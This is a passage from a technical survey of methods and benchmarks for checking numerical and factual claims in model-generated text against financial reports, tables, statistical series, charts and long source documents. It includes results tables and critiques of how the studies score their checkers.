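| | Overt | Covert, explicit | Covert, implicit |
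|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "USD 1.3 billion" | "3.3 billion" | "maintained stable debt levels" |
| Flagged before tuning | 5.4% | 3.8% | 17.9% |
| Flagged after tuning on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Flagged after adding questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |
| Fabrications that the patterns missed | 1.1% | 46.6% | 45.7% |
| Correct outputs that the patterns flagged | 13.0% | 3.8% | 12.0% |

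The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last model, but its tables report 218 of 240 summaries, which is 90.8%. For the untuned model, the tables count 15 flagged summaries, or 6.3%, not 5.4%. Fourteen of those 15 came from real reports that contained amounts, and Li and Liu attribute them to false alarms on correctly copied figures. The untuned model's true rate of overt fabrication was therefore probably close to zero.

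The tuned models had learned stock phrases. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from the model tuned on financial writing alone. One passage included the 142% growth in Nvidia's data centre revenue but no sum of money. The untuned model repeated the 142%. Both tuned models gave the company's revenue as $1.3 billion, with growth of 13% in one summary and 11% in the other.

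The calculation exercises did not help. To check whether the larger amount of training explained the increase, Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate of overt fabrication was 64.6%, against 90.8% for the model that had also seen questions and calculations. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the writing-only model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for fabrication. The experiment also covers one small, older model and mostly synthetic training material, so its rates can't be used to estimate those of current large models. But it shows that a model can learn to write like a financial analyst while becoming less likely to leave out numbers it does not have.

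The bottom two rows of the table matter most for a checker. Patterns are good at finding amounts with a currency sign, and they missed only one of 88 overt fabrications in the labelled sample. Without the currency sign, they missed nearly half. They are also poor at matching amounts written in different formats, since "$4.58 billion" and a table entry of 4,580 share few characters.

Claims made in words are even harder to check. Li and Liu's patterns treat "revenue increased" as supported if "increased" occurs anywhere in the source, even if the source says that costs increased. An invented amount can also match an unrelated number by chance, especially in a long report with thousands of figures. Pattern matching is useful for finding invented amounts quickly, but a match does not show that a figure is right.

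### Figures without a source document

Some generated text has no source document. If a model writes from memory that unemployment fell to 3.5%, a checker can only measure factuality and has to find the evidence itself. Most research on this problem uses claims that journalists have already checked.

The main collection, *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), contains 15,514 claims with quantities or dates from 45 fact-checking organizations, along with 423,320 passages from web searches. It excludes results from fact-checking sites so that a system cannot simply look up the verdict. One claim is that under a Republican tax plan, US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence contains both numbers, but the increase applies to only 8 million of nearly 122 million households in the lower income groups. The claim is false because it overstates how many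 families the increase affects, but a system that only compared digits would accept it.

Each claim is labelled true, false or conflicting. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) defines "conflicting" as evidence that is ambiguous, contradictory or only partly supportive. The best system that V and colleagues tried had a macro-F1 of 58.3 out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each label, and macro-F1 averages those scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

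CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking competition, still uses these claims. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) adds 3,260 Arabic and 2,808 Spanish claims to the English ones. Systems in the 2026 contest had to rank several chains of reasoning that a language model had written about each claim, and reach a verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 59.0 for its best English system. The system's F1 was only 12.7 on conflicting claims, meaning those that are half-true, which implies an average of about 82 on the other two labels.

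Splitting claims into parts lowered the score to 55.8. This doesn't refute checking claims one by one, because a small model did the splitting, and in training each part received the whole claim's label. If a false claim had one true half, the system was trained to label that half false.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested whether models notice a changed number when they have the right evidence. They altered the figures in true QuanTemp claims to make the claims false, for example by changing an unemployment rate of 3.5% to "six percent". GPT-5.4 Pro judged 74.0% of the altered claims correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.9%.

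| Alteration | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| Wrong value with "about" | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Random number of the same length | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Wrong value in the other format (words or digits) | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Opposite sign | 39.2% | 53.9% |
| Number replaced by # symbols | 17.0% | 19.6% |

The low averages come largely from the last row. Aarnes and Setty count a claim with its number hidden as false, but a reader could reasonably call it unverifiable, and the models could answer only "true" or "false". Without those claims, GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy would be about 87%. It would still miss roughly one wrong figure in eight when given the correct evidence, although newer models may do better.

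Training on altered claims helped a great deal. An open model with eight billion parameters, trained only on unaltered claims, correctly judged 95.8% of the original true claims but only 8.7% of the altered ones. It had evidently learned to judge claims without using their numbers. After training on both kinds, it correctly judged 97.7% of the altered claims, and the best training mix raised this to 98.7%. However, when Aarnes and Setty left claims with hidden numbers out of the training, accuracy on those claims fell to 13.4%. A small trained checker may therefore miss kinds of error that were missing from its training.

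In practice, whoever checks a claim must also find the evidence, which is often the harder part. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) rebuilt the QuanTemp evidence for this reason in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*. They broke claims into the questions a human fact-checker would research, and guarded against using evidence that would not have been available at the time.

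For many figures, the best evidence is a statistical series. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) pairs 304 published claims with 400 series from Our World in Data, a website that compiles public statistics. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict on 63.6% of the claims and GPT-5.2 on 62.9%. A system that always answered "refuted" would be right on 54%.

The models often chose the wrong data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 out of 100 for selecting the right series and years. The choice of years can decide the verdict. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, made a claim about emissions and economic growth since 1990. Gemini used data only up to 2019 and found support for the claim. The human fact-checkers included 2020, when the pandemic changed the figures, and objected that Johnson had left that year out.

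*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on checking claims against 80 databases. The databases average 4.6 million records, far too many for a model to read, so the models had to write database queries instead. GPT-5 mini was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and 17 of the models scored below 55%. The test covered only smaller or cheaper models, so the best current ones might score higher.

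93% of GPT-5 mini's queries ran successfully, and the failed ones were spread evenly across right and wrong verdicts, so faulty code was not the main problem.

The models also had trouble recognizing when a database could not settle a claim. GPT-5 mini gave a definite verdict on 22% of such claims. Many small open models made the opposite mistake, and Qwen3 8B answered "not enough information" for about half the claims that the data could settle. An evaluator should therefore count unverifiable claims separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show which of these mistakes a checker makes.

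*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, also concludes that identifying the measure a claim refers to is harder than doing the arithmetic. It adds that there is no accepted way to specify the period covered by a claim such as "unemployment is falling", or the revision of the data to check it against. Agencies revise their statistics, so a figure that was correct when a model wrote it can be wrong a year later. A verdict based on outside data should therefore record the series, the period and the data's release date so that others can repeat the check.

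## Checking statements against tables

The evidence for a figure in a financial text is usually a table cell, and the cell contains only digits. Its meaning comes from the row label, the column heading, any wider heading above that, a unit printed once at the top, and sometimes a footnote. A checker has to combine these before it can compare the cell with a claim.

Suppose the Harrow Foods report breaks down revenue like this, under the heading "in millions of dollars":

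| | Last quarter, 2024 | Last quarter, 2023 | Full year, 2024 | Full year, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 39.8 | 36.9 | 148.3 | 139.5 |
| Frozen food | 33.1 | 29.2 | 121.9 | 110.4 |
| Total retail | 72.9 | 66.1 | 270.2 | 249.9 |
| Catering* | 37.5 | 34.0 | 142.4 | 130.3 |
| Total revenue | 110.4 | 100.1 | 412.6 | 380.2 |

*The full-year figure for 2024 includes $8.0 million from a business that Harrow Foods bought in March.

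| Generated statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retail revenue was $270.2 million in 2024. | True | Row, column and unit all match. |
| Retail revenue was $249.9 million in 2024. | False | The cell belongs to 2023. |
| Revenue was $270.2 million in 2024. | False | The cell is a subtotal that leaves out catering. |
| Catering revenue was $37.5 million in 2024. | False | The cell covers only the last quarter. |
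| Catering grew 9.3% in 2024, not counting acquisitions. | False | Without the $8.0 million in the footnote, growth was 3.1%. |

Every amount in the false statements is in the table, and the 9.3% is correctly calculated from two of its cells. The number 110.4 appears twice, as a year's frozen-food revenue and as a quarter's total revenue, so a checker that searches for digits may find a different cell from the one the generator used.

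Turning the table into a list of records first makes claims easier to check. The cell 249.9 becomes "total retail revenue, full year 2023, $249.9 million, subtotal of bakery and frozen food". The checker can then compare each claim with a record field by field.

Real spreadsheets make this conversion difficult. In *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting tasks, 92.4% of the tasks involve more than one sheet, and the average is eight. Most of the spreadsheets have complex layout features such as nested headers, merged cells and blank rows. Earlier research used much tidier tables. TabFact, a large data set from 2020, tests whether a model can tell if a table supports a statement. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) describes TabFact's tables as simplified and well structured.

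### Hiding a figure and asking for it back

Writing test questions about tables by hand is slow. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, avoid it by using sentences that companies have already written about their own tables. The method has five steps:

1. Take the part of a US annual report in which management discusses the results. Separate the tables, along with the sentence that introduces each one, from the rest of the text.
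2. Find a number with a unit in the remaining text and hide it.
3. Ask three language models whether the tables and nearby text are enough to recover the number. Keep it only if all three say yes.
4. Give the model under test the incomplete sentence, the sentences on either side, the tables, and a hint about whether the answer is a percentage or an amount.
5. Convert the answer and the original to the same scale and compare them, so that "$1,230 million" matches "USD 1.23 billion". The comparison rounds both numbers to the coarser precision, which lets some vague answers pass.

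The company's own figure serves as the correct answer, so an organization can build the same test from its internal reports.

To test whether the models' votes in the third step were reliable, Zhang and colleagues had financial experts label 1,124 figures from nine companies. The experts judged only 300 recoverable. A checker with only the tables and the neighbouring sentences would therefore lack evidence for most figures in this kind of text, and should label them unverifiable rather than wrong.

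When all three models voted that a figure was recoverable, the experts agreed in 276 of 287 cases. The main test set, with 2,406 figures from 453 companies, relies on the models' votes alone. If the same error rate applies to it, about 4% of its figures aren't recoverable, and a score of about 96% is close to the maximum. The voting also excluded 24 of the 300 figures that the experts considered recoverable, and these were probably harder than average. The three voters (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were among the models tested, which may have helped their scores.

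Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the main set, with 95.6% overall and 97.0% on figures it could copy from a single cell. The smaller expert-labelled set is better for comparing question types, because people assigned them.

| Model | Copy one cell (212 figures) | Compare one quantity across periods or categories (58) | Combine two quantities (22) | Combine three or more (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
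| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0% |

The dramatic results in the last column come from only eight figures. The main set has ten figures of this type, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered nine, Claude Sonnet 4 eight and GPT-4.1 three. Only weaker models scored near zero. These ten may be among the easier ones, because in the main set Zhang and colleagues took each figure's type from the models that had recovered it. The four types cover 2,386 figures, which leaves 20 without a type, presumably because no model recovered them.

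In one of the hardest examples, a property fund bought 90% of a venture for a hidden amount. The venture had paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of that price. A table gave the company's 18.1% stake in the centre and its $7.2 million share of the debt. Gemini 2.5 Pro used these figures to calculate a total mortgage of $39.7 million, subtracted it from the price and took 90% of the rest, which gave the correct $20.2 million. The exact match depended on rounding, since the unrounded calculation gives $20.1 million.

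Simple errors of scale were much more common in some models. Llama 3.3 70B often gave answers such as "$150" for $150 million, and correcting these alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

### Complete statements and irregular layouts

The tables in FAITH come from one section of a report, while Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, gave models complete financial statements from 829 Chinese listed companies. Inputs in their benchmark, FinIndices, average about 16,000 tokens and reach about 33,000, while those in FinQA average about 1,000. The model has to calculate either one financial indicator or a table of them, which has about eight values on average.

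The financial statements contain many cells that a model could easily mistake for the right one. Figures for the parent company alone appear alongside those for the whole group. Interim reports give totals since January, so if revenue was 190 million yuan after six months and 300 million after nine, third-quarter revenue was 110 million, a number that may not appear in any of the reports. For some questions, Tong and colleagues also left out a necessary report to see whether models would answer "Insufficient information" instead of using the nearest column.

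| Model | One value, formula given | One value, no formula | Table, formula given | Table, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |

These models are at least a generation newer than those in FAITH, though their successors are already in use. Accuracy dropped sharply without the formula, so a checker that recalculates indicators should have written definitions of them, including which items to count. For instance, "invested capital" depends on which debts bear interest, which the balance sheet doesn't label.

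Tong and colleagues also conclude that producing a table weakens a model's reasoning. Their scores don't establish this, because a table counts as correct only if every value is right. If errors were independent, a score of 70.7% on tables of eight values would mean about 96% of individual values were correct, which is higher than the 79.6% on single values. Their examples are more persuasive. In a table of growth rates, a model compared a company's net assets with those at the start of the year instead of on the same date a year earlier, and got −3.25% instead of −4.22%. It had avoided this mistake when answering a single question about another company.

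The scoring formula checks only that each required value occurs somewhere in the model's table, so an answer with the 2023 and 2024 columns swapped would get full marks. A better scorer would also check that each value appears under the correct row and column labels.

The answer key also needs checking. Experts audited the 640 questions in the test set and corrected errors in the answers. On tables with formulas, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% on the test set, but only 34.5% on the training set and 26.6% on the development set, neither of which was audited. Wrong answers in the key probably explain much of this difference, although the questions may also differ in difficulty.

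Unlike company accounts, which follow accounting standards, the spreadsheets that private equity funds send to investors have no standard layout. They are also confidential, so Ravnik and colleagues copied the layouts of eight real ones and filled them with invented companies and values. They made three versions of each and asked each of ten model configurations about 500 questions. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 82.4%, even though the scoring could accept numbers up to 5% off.

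On the largest file, with 152 companies in eight funds, the models averaged only 48.6% accuracy, though this average includes old models such as GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 82%, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking both fell to 55%. File size alone therefore doesn't make every model inaccurate, but these scores are based on just 22 questions.

Layout also made a large difference. For one spreadsheet, average accuracy was 55.2% on one rearranged version and 86.2% on another. Both versions came from the same data, with about a third of the rows removed. The second version may have been easier because it printed averages under each fund, and some of the questions asked for averages. Ravnik and colleagues suggest instead that the first version was harder because they had removed the column naming each company's fund, but this is less likely because they removed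 it from the second version too.

The models received these spreadsheets as plain text, with commas between the cells. This common practice discards bold type, colours, borders and merged cells, which often show where a fund begins or which rows are subtotals. Whoever converts the file for a checker can keep this information in words, for example by marking a row "subtotal" or repeating a merged heading over every column it covers.

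Accuracy also depended on the type of question. The three best models correctly answered 93.6% of simple lookups, but only 66.7% of counting questions (such as how many companies each fund contains) and 33.3% of questions about median debt ratios. Ravnik and colleagues recommend having a model extract the values and ordinary code do the calculations, although they did not test this.

### Naming the cell

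If a model names the cells it used, as in "E7 divided by E8", a person can check them quickly, but models are often bad at naming cells. In *VITAB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave open models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked which cells supported the answer. Because the models already had the answer, the test measures whether they can find the evidence, not whether they can report how they reached their own answers.

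The main comparison uses four models with four billion parameters each, on 200 tables in each of three formats.

| Format of the table | Correct answers to the questions | Correct cells | Correct row | Correct column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 48.7% | 33.9% | 61.0% | 44.2% |
| Markdown (plain text laid out as a grid) | 55.1% | 25.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| JSON (nested labels and values) | 55.2% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 26.2% |

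In the first two formats, models found the row much more often than the column. The columns in a financial table are usually time periods, so this weakness leads to wrong-year errors.

Larger models did better. Qwen3-VL 32B named the right cells for 70.1% of images and 59.0% of Markdown tables when it reasoned step by step. But no model scored above about 1.5% on JSON. These uniformly low scores may partly reflect how the test labels cells in JSON, since the same models could answer questions from JSON tables. The largest model tested had 38 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial models.

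A cell reference is still useful if the checker verifies it. Code can fetch the cell and check that its value matches the claim and that its row and column headings match the claim's quantity and period. Alqurnawi and colleagues found that a model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its references were right, so the checker should verify every reference, not only those the model marks as uncertain.

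### Turning statements into code

Some claims about a table depend on many cells at once. "Most of Harrow Foods' product lines grew by more than 9% in 2024" has no single cell to look up, but it has an exact meaning. If *R* is the set of product lines and *S* is the set of things that grew by more than 9%, then:

$$\text{most}(R,S)\iff |R\cap S|>\tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

In other words, more than half of the product lines must have grown by more than 9%. A language model can translate the statement into a short Python function, which the checker runs on the table:

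```python
def most_lines_grew_over_9_percent(table):
    growth = table["2024"] / table["2023"] - 1
    return (growth > 0.09).sum() > len(table) / 2
```

Bakery grew 6.3%, frozen food 10.4% and catering 9.3%, so two of the three lines qualify and the statement is true. But if the function runs on the full table, it also counts "Total retail" and "Total revenue" as product lines. Both grew by less than 9%, so only two of five rows qualify and the function wrongly returns "false".

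In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how often such translations fail. They had GPT-5.5 create 100 tables of 15 rows on subjects such as healthcare and sports. Four open models then wrote 20 statements about each table, using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". Each model also wrote Python functions to check its own statements. It saw the statements and column names but not the cells, so that it could not tailor the code to particular values.

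People then judged the statements for 30 tables from each model, 2,400 statements in all.

| Model | True according to the code | True according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

The code and the people disagreed on 211 statements, with the code rejecting 172 true ones and accepting 39 false ones. The published percentages imply that the code flagged about 610 statements as false, and about 438 of them were. Its recall was therefore about 92% and its precision about 72%. An evaluator who used the code to measure the error rate would get 25% instead of 20%.

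Eida and colleagues found several recurring faults, mostly in code from the smallest model. Some functions treated "most" as "all", so a single exception made the statement false. Others rejected "X or Y" when only one of the two was true. In at least eight cases the function reported no violations but still returned "false".

To guard against these faults, the checker can first run the function on two tiny tables, one that makes the statement true and one that makes it false. A function that confuses "most" with "all" will fail on the first table if that table includes an exception. People have to write or at least review these tables, because a model that misreads the statement may build the same misreading into them.

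Depending on the model, between 5 and 22 of the 100 tables got no verdict because the model failed to produce usable statements or code. An evaluator should report these cases separately, since leaving them out can make a checker look more reliable than it is.

The tables were also clean grids without subtotals, footnotes or nested headings. The 97.5% agreement shows that GPT-OSS 120B usually interpreted the statements correctly, but not that it could have handled the Harrow Foods table. That model was released in 2025, and Llama 3.1 is older. Newer models probably write better code, but they still need to identify which rows are subtotals.

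### Charts drawn from the wrong data

A chart is harder to check than a table because it doesn't show the underlying numbers. If a generator swaps the 2023 and 2024 columns of the Harrow Foods table, the chart shows revenue falling instead of rising, but its bars are neat and its labels are correct, so a reader can't detect the mistake from the chart alone.

*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores how well a model makes charts in three stages: extracting the source values, calculating the values to plot, and drawing the chart. The 1,482 tasks use scientific papers, company filings, and market reports that average 218 pages. For the first two stages, an F1 score between 0 and 1 compares the model's numbers with those of expert annotators. For the third, a model that can read images answers yes-or-no questions about whether the chart follows the instructions, presents the data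 in the right form, and is readable.

On the market reports, Gemini 3 Pro produced a chart in 98.4% of tasks and passed 74.3% of the visual checks, but its F1 was only 0.20 for the source values and 0.45 for the plotted values. Claude 4.5 Opus similarly passed 69.6% of the visual checks, but its F1 was 0.18 for the source values and 0.28 for the plotted values.

These results show that a good-looking chart is weak evidence of correct data, but not what share of the charts were wrong. A pass rate and an F1 score are different measures, and both missing and wrong values lower F1. Oddly, the plotted values scored higher than the source values from which the models should have calculated them. The models may have used figures they didn't list, in which case the lower score exaggerates how often they misread the reports.

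On scientific papers, the models made most of their errors in calculation. When they received only the experimental data needed for the chart, their average F1 was 0.69 for source values but 0.24 for plotted values. A checker that confirmed only the source values would have missed most of the errors. As in FinIndices, the scoring matches numbers without their labels, so a correct value under the wrong year would still count as correct. The commercial models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors.

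An evaluator can avoid judging the chart image by requiring the generator to supply the plotted values as a table, with the source cells and formula for each. The checker can then verify each value like any other quoted or derived figure. It also has to confirm that the chart's code reads from this table, because a generator can supply correct data and still hard-code different numbers in the chart.

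## Checking a text against a long source document

The full Harrow Foods annual report might run to 100,000 tokens, and a two-page summary of it might contain 30 claims. To judge a claim, a checker needs the right passages from the report. It can search for passages that resemble the claim, compare the claim with every part of the report in turn, or read the whole report at once.

The table gives rough costs, assuming that a search returns about 2,500 tokens for each claim.

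| Procedure | Tokens to read for 30 claims | What it can miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve passages for each claim | 75,000 | Evidence that the search doesn't find | There are many texts to check, and most claims rest on one passage |
| Check every chunk and combine the verdicts | 3 million | Evidence split between chunks | The checker is small but has to cover the whole source |
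| Give the checker the whole source | 3 million, or 100,000 if it judges all the claims in one call | Details buried in a long input | The checker is a strong model, and claims combine several passages or may have no evidence at all |

Checking every chunk requires processing as much text as giving the checker the whole report 30 times, but it can still take much less compute because a small model can do it.

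### Retrieving passages for each sentence

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, describe a retrieval method that later researchers have reused. It extends a checker built for short texts to a source of any length:

1. Split the summary and the source into sentences. Convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
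2. For each summary sentence, find the *K* source sentences with the most similar embeddings. Bishop and colleagues use *K* = 3.
3. Widen each of these by *w* sentences on either side. With *w* = 1, this gives three snippets of three sentences each.
4. Score the summary sentence against each snippet with the short-text checker.
5. Keep the highest of the *K* scores.
6. Average the results over all the sentences in the summary.

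For a summary with *m* sentences, where *M* is the short-text checker, *s<sub>j</sub>* is a summary sentence and *d<sub>j,k</sub>* is one of its snippets, the score is:

$$F=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{1\le k\le K} M\left(s_j,\ d_{j,k}^{(w)}\right)$$

For *M*, Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence given the snippet. Scoring 15 summaries of medical papers took 8 seconds using the best three source sentences and 134 seconds using every source sentence. The faster version's scores also correlated slightly better with human judgement (0.610) than the exhaustive version's (0.575). BARTScore on its own, which cuts off the end of a long paper, had a correlation of 0.440.

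These correlations probably overstate how well the method works. The human annotators did not read the papers. For each sentence they saw two snippets, which Bishop and colleagues had also chosen by comparing embeddings. If the search missed the evidence for a true sentence, the annotators and the checker would both have marked the sentence down, and this would have counted as agreement. On a separate set of 40 summaries, whose annotators had considered the whole article, the correlation was only 0.29. The sets differed in other ways too. Those annotators agreed with each other less often, and plain BARTScore also did worse there (0.22, against 0.39 on the first set of medical papers). Still, 0.29 is the better guide to how the method performs when evidence could be anywhere in the source.

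### Claims that rest on two passages

Suppose the summary states that Harrow Foods closed the factory that made most of its frozen food. Page 14 of the report gives the Millbrook factory's share of frozen food production as 62%, and page 81 mentions that the company closed Millbrook in November. The claim is faithful, but neither passage supports it alone. Even if the search finds both passages, the method scores the claim against each one separately and keeps the higher score, so the claim still gets a low score.

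Keeping the maximum also causes the opposite error. If page 3 announces a dividend of 12 cents and page 96 reports that the board withdrew it, a claim that the company will pay 12 cents gets a high score from page 3, and the low score from page 96 has no effect.

Joining the snippets before scoring them helps in both cases if the search has found both passages and the checker can read them together. For the dividend, the search would also have to look for passages that report later changes to a fact, and these may share few words with the claim.

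### An average can hide an error

The last step of the method averages the sentence scores, and in a long summary this can bury a false sentence.

| | Sentence scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with one false sentence | Nineteen at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Summary without errors | Twenty at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

By the average, the summary with the false sentence is the better of the two. The longer the summary, the less one error matters.

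Using the lowest score instead ranks these two summaries correctly, but the result then depends on the checker's worst mistake. If a checker wrongly flags 4% of correct sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 56% of error-free 20-sentence summaries. An evaluator who wants to find errors should therefore keep the individual scores and look at the lowest ones, rather than reduce the summary to one number.

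Zhong and Litman have tried a middle course, which gives more weight to sentences that are more likely to be wrong. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, used a parser to turn each summary into a tree that shows which clauses carry the main point and which only support it. In 3,138 annotated sentences, errors were more common in sentences that were less central to the summary, and in those that combined several clauses. The first part of their adjustment raises each sentence's score *s<sub>i</sub>* to a power:

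$$s_i' = s_i^{\,1+(\bar{x}-x_i)}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* measures how central the sentence is, and *x̄* is the average for the summary. The score of a less central sentence is raised to a power above 1, which lowers it. With a power of 1.3, for example, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.41. A second adjustment lowers the scores of complex sentences in the same way.

The gains from reweighting were small. With the MiniCheck checker, it raised the AUC on summaries of government reports from 83.2% to 84.8% but lowered it on summaries of legal opinions from 61.1% to 59.8%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than an unfaithful one, so guessing gives 50%. Reweighting also doesn't solve the problem in the table. Even if it cut the false sentence's score to zero and left the others unchanged, the average would be 0.9025, still above the error-free summary's 0.90.

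### How stable the scores are

A checker should give the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. Mujahid and colleagues tested whether six checkers do this, using Bishop and colleagues' retrieval method. They used human-written summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments, and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its meaning: paraphrasing, simplifying, replacing words with synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, shortening, adding logically equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

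The table shows average scores for three of the checkers on the court judgments.

| Version of the summary | AlignScore | MiniCheck | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Synonyms | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrased | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Shortened | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Negations added | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

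Scores from AlignScore, an entailment-based checker, fell by more than a quarter when only the wording changed. Scores from MiniCheck and UniEval changed much less, except on the negated versions.

Many of the negated rewrites that Mujahid and colleagues used to test the checkers seem to have changed the meaning of the original summary, which weakens their conclusion that the checkers can't handle negation. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other rewrite. They argue that this is expected because individual sentences can look contradictory while the whole summary keeps its meaning, but their own example suggests otherwise. The original says that certain models learn from observations of fluid dynamics, while the supposedly equivalent version says that they don't learn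 from observations, so a checker was right to lower its score for that sentence.

Adding an unrelated sentence from the source raised AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.58. The source fully supports the copied sentence, which raises the average. A generator could therefore improve its score by padding its summaries with quotations from the source.

The size of the snippets also changed the scores. AlignScore's average on the court judgments was 0.36 with single sentences (*w* = 0), 0.52 with one sentence added on each side and 0.64 with two. MiniCheck's average rose from 0.47 to 0.60, while the averages for the two versions of SummaC barely changed. A summary with an average AlignScore or MiniCheck score would fail a threshold of 0.5 at one snippet size and pass it at another, so a threshold is only valid for the snippet size used to set it.

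Mujahid and colleagues treat these higher scores as an improvement, but they had no human verdicts to compare them with. A wider snippet could raise scores by supplying missing context or just by including more text that resembles the claim. Bishop and colleagues, who had human verdicts, found almost no difference between window sizes (correlations of 0.595 to 0.610). MiniCheck's results are the best sign that snippets lose evidence. Its average of 0.84 in the table appears to come from reading each judgment in full, and with snippets it never exceeded 0.60 on the same human-written summaries.

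Scores also depended on how much of the source a claim resembled. Mujahid and colleagues measured this as the average similarity between the claim's embedding and those of all the source sentences. A general statement about a court's reasoning, for example, resembles many sentences but may not follow from any one of them. Broad claims like this scored lower than specific ones on the judgments and, to a lesser extent, on the stories. They often scored higher on the computer science papers, perhaps because several papers made the same point. An evaluator comparing two generators should therefore check whether one writes in more general terms.

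### Splitting the source into chunks

Checking every chunk removes the risk that a search misses the evidence, but a chunk boundary can still separate a sentence from its context. *Enoki* (2026) makes this separation less likely by starting each chunk with the last sentence of the previous one. It then checks every fact against every chunk and keeps the highest entailment score for each fact.

The overlap does not help with the Millbrook claim, because its evidence is 67 pages apart. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to cover such cases by splitting the source at five scales, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks. This makes 31 chunks, so each claim needs at most 31 passes through the entailment model, however long the document is. But longer documents make each pass longer. Each scale covers the whole source, so checking 30 claims against a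 100,000-token report means reading 15 million tokens, and even the smallest chunks have about 6,250 tokens.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) combines a local check on overlapping groups of sentences with a second check on the whole context. The second check matters because the document as a whole can support a claim that no single group of sentences supports.

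More chunks also mean more chances for a mistake. Suppose a report has 40 chunks, and the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly finding support for an invented claim in each one. If these mistakes are independent and one supporting chunk is enough, the invented claim has a 33% chance of passing. Requiring a quotation from the supporting chunk can guard against this. If one chunk supports a claim and another contradicts it, as with the dividend, the checker should send both passages to a person instead of choosing the higher score.

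Where the source is split also matters. Besides adjusting sentence scores, Zhong and Litman used their parser to split the source at its main structural breaks instead of after a fixed number of words. The table shows the effect on AUC for two checkers.

| Source | MiniCheck, usual chunks | MiniCheck, structural chunks | AlignScore, usual chunks | AlignScore, structural chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
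| Government reports | 83.2% | 87.5% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| Scientific papers | 78.7% | 85.2% | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| Legal opinions | 61.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 59.4% |
| Groups of news articles | 57.7% | 44.8% | 46.7% | 45.9% |

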